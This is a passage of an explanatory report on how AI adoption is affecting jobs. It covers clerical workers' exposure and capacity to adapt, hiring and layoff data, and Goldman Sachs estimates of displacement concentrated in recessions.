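| Computing | 0.60 |
| Legal | 0.47 |
| Production | 0.31 |
| Sales | 0.30 |
| Management | 0.14 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.10 |

The ranking shows the direction executives expect, but not how many jobs will go, since a firm that replaces one clerk counts as much as one that replaces a thousand. Half of the finance chiefs said AI would not replace any roles.

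On average, respondents also expect the share of their staff in routine clerical roles to fall by more than two percentage points between 2025 and 2028. In a firm where clerks make up a fifth of the staff, that would remove about one clerical job in ten if total employment stayed the same.

Finance chiefs expect skilled technical roles, such as engineers and data analysts, to grow. But they expect most of the clerical losses at large firms and most of the technical gains at small ones, so a bank that cuts a payroll clerk's job may not have another to offer. The growth in technical roles may not help beginners either, because a company can hire many more engineers while giving beginners a smaller share of the jobs, as Anthropic has done.

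Experience also seems to protect clerks less than it protects professionals. In the payroll data, exposed occupations with few graduates have fallen behind among workers up to age 30, not only among those under 26. Remote work is a poor explanation, because tellers, file clerks and receptionists mostly have to work on site.

Goldman Sachs studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, more than half of them clerical, including typists, telephone operators and file clerks. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in five years, according to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, 赵颖's Chinese account of the research. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had hit them hard, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for clerks in general.

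### Why equal exposure does unequal harm

Two people can have equally exposed jobs and lose very different amounts if those jobs disappear. Suppose a 28-year-old financial analyst earning $80,000 is out of work for 10 weeks and then finds a job at the same pay. She loses about $15,000, or about a fifth of her annual salary. Suppose a 55-year-old secretary earning $45,000 is out of work for 25 weeks and then works for 15% less pay until she retires ten years later. She loses about $89,000, or almost two years of her old pay.

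Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well people in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Their index combines savings, age, how well a worker's skills transfer to other occupations, and how many jobs there are nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Many are well-paid professionals with savings who live in large cities.

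Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, had high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt. Most do clerical and administrative work, and about 86% are women. They make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, especially in the Mountain West and Midwest, where universities and government offices employ many administrators and there are fewer other office jobs.

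The index probably understates the risk to clerks, because it is based on what happens when one person loses a job. A bookkeeper's skills transfer most easily to other clerical work, which is also exposed to AI. If many employers cut clerical jobs at once, bookkeepers will compete with each other for the remaining jobs. But the index uses averages for whole occupations, and many secretaries have savings or live in cities with many employers.

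Young people have been less likely to get jobs exposed to AI, while older people find it harder to recover after losing one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that among workers who lose their jobs, those aged 35 and over are suffering most, with searches lasting about five weeks longer. Graduates who miss out on a first job may still lose more in the long run, because that job would have given them the experience employers now want.

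### Fewer openings before layoffs

Firms have so far adjusted mainly by advertising fewer jobs and not replacing everyone who leaves. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 (3.4% of employment, a low rate) and laid off 1.6 million (1%). The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record in early November.

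Relying on people to leave is cheap and avoids bad publicity, but its speed depends on the job market. Suppose a firm wants to cut 100 clerical jobs to 70. If a fifth of its clerks leave each year, it reaches 70 in about 19 months. If only a tenth leave, because other jobs are scarce, it would take almost three and a half years, and the firm may turn to layoffs instead.

Firms can also cut labour costs by lowering pay, but the evidence on this conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, including for new hires. But Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Azar and co-authors in which starting pay for junior posts at exposed firms fell by 6.3%. The results may differ partly because Azar and co-authors used job advertisements and online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data. The payroll figures also leave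 out bonuses and shares, which firms can reduce more easily than salaries. In Denmark, chatbots had no detectable effect on users' pay or hours.

Employers can also keep the same number of staff but change their tasks. This is probably the most common adjustment and the hardest to see in employment records. A finance department may use AI to enter invoices and have its clerks handle disputed ones. The clerks keep their jobs, but when one leaves, the firm may look for someone with different skills.

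Employers have attributed few layoffs to AI in most months. Goldman counted about 1,200 in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. American employers lay off more people than that total in an average week. But firms don't always give a reason for layoffs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

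### AI-heavy industries

Some industries now produce much more with fewer people. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that output per worker in information, professional services and finance has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2%. These industries account for about 15% of American jobs. In the rest of the private economy, growth in output per worker rose only from 0.9% to 1.4% a year.

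The information industry, which includes software, telecoms and data processing, raised its output by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while cutting its workforce by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by 50%. It would have risen by 35% without the job cuts, so most of the gain came from higher output. But the industry also sells AI and the computing it needs, so part of its growth comes from other firms' spending on AI rather than its own use of AI. The job cuts may also partly correct over-hiring during the pandemic.

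Goldman found that service industries that use AI more in their daily operations have higher unemployment and weaker employment growth. Both links are only correlations, and the one with employment growth is fragile. It was statistically significant in a note of 26 October 2026 but not in the bank's report four days earlier.

AI's effect on total employment is still tiny. Employment in the most exposed industries was about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and hiring to build data centres and other AI projects roughly offset that shortfall.

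### Whether wider cuts are waiting for a recession

Goldman's economists think the calm in the labour market may end with the next downturn. They analysed several decades of American data and found that the share of workers in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed fairly stable while the economy grew (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

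Several things could produce this pattern. When sales are rising, a manager has little reason to push through an unpopular reorganisation and can give spare staff other work. In a recession, the firm has to cut costs and has fewer orders to lose if the change goes badly. Fewer people quit in a recession, so the firm also can't rely on resignations to reduce its staff.

Goldman expects AI eventually to raise productivity in rich countries by 15%. In the past, each 1% productivity gain from new technology came with a rise of up to 0.6 percentage points in the share of workers who left or lost their jobs, so the bank estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers (15 × 0.6). Each 1% gain also reduced hiring by about 0.2 points, which would lower employment by about another 3%.

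The harm would depend heavily on timing. Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist behind the estimate, has put the 9% at about 15 million people over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year, which would add about 8% to the roughly 19 million people American employers already lay off annually. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a single year of recession, layoffs would rise by almost 40%, and those people would be looking for work when few firms were hiring.

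In the 25 disrupted occupations, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A three-point rise would therefore increase the average fall from 25% to about 37%.

The history is suggestive, but it covers only four recessions, and each had other causes of job loss. Manufacturers were moving work abroad in the 2000s, for example, and the pandemic closed shops and offices in 2020. The 9% also depends on a productivity gain that hasn't happened yet. The jobs in Goldman's sample shrank more because people left or lost them than because firms hired less, whereas AI has so far affected mainly hiring. Goldman would say the difference is because the economy is healthy and only 23% of American workplaces have built AI into any of their regular work.

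The political writer Richard Hanania doubts that the cuts are coming. He argues that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as loyalty or having somebody to share the blame. This may explain why some firms haven't used the time that AI saves. But it doesn't really contradict Goldman, because owners are most likely to overrule such managers in a recession.

AI could also make the next round of job cuts faster than earlier ones. A factory replacing workers with machines in a recession had to find money for the machines just as its sales were falling. Most firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey rent AI through subscriptions and need little capital to expand its use. They would still have to reorganise the work, and a firm that has done so while business was good can cut jobs sooner than one that starts in the slump.

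Goldman expects firms to keep hiring and dismissing few people for another year, and it doesn't forecast a recession for 2027. Most clerks would then keep their jobs, but many graduates would still be looking for their first.
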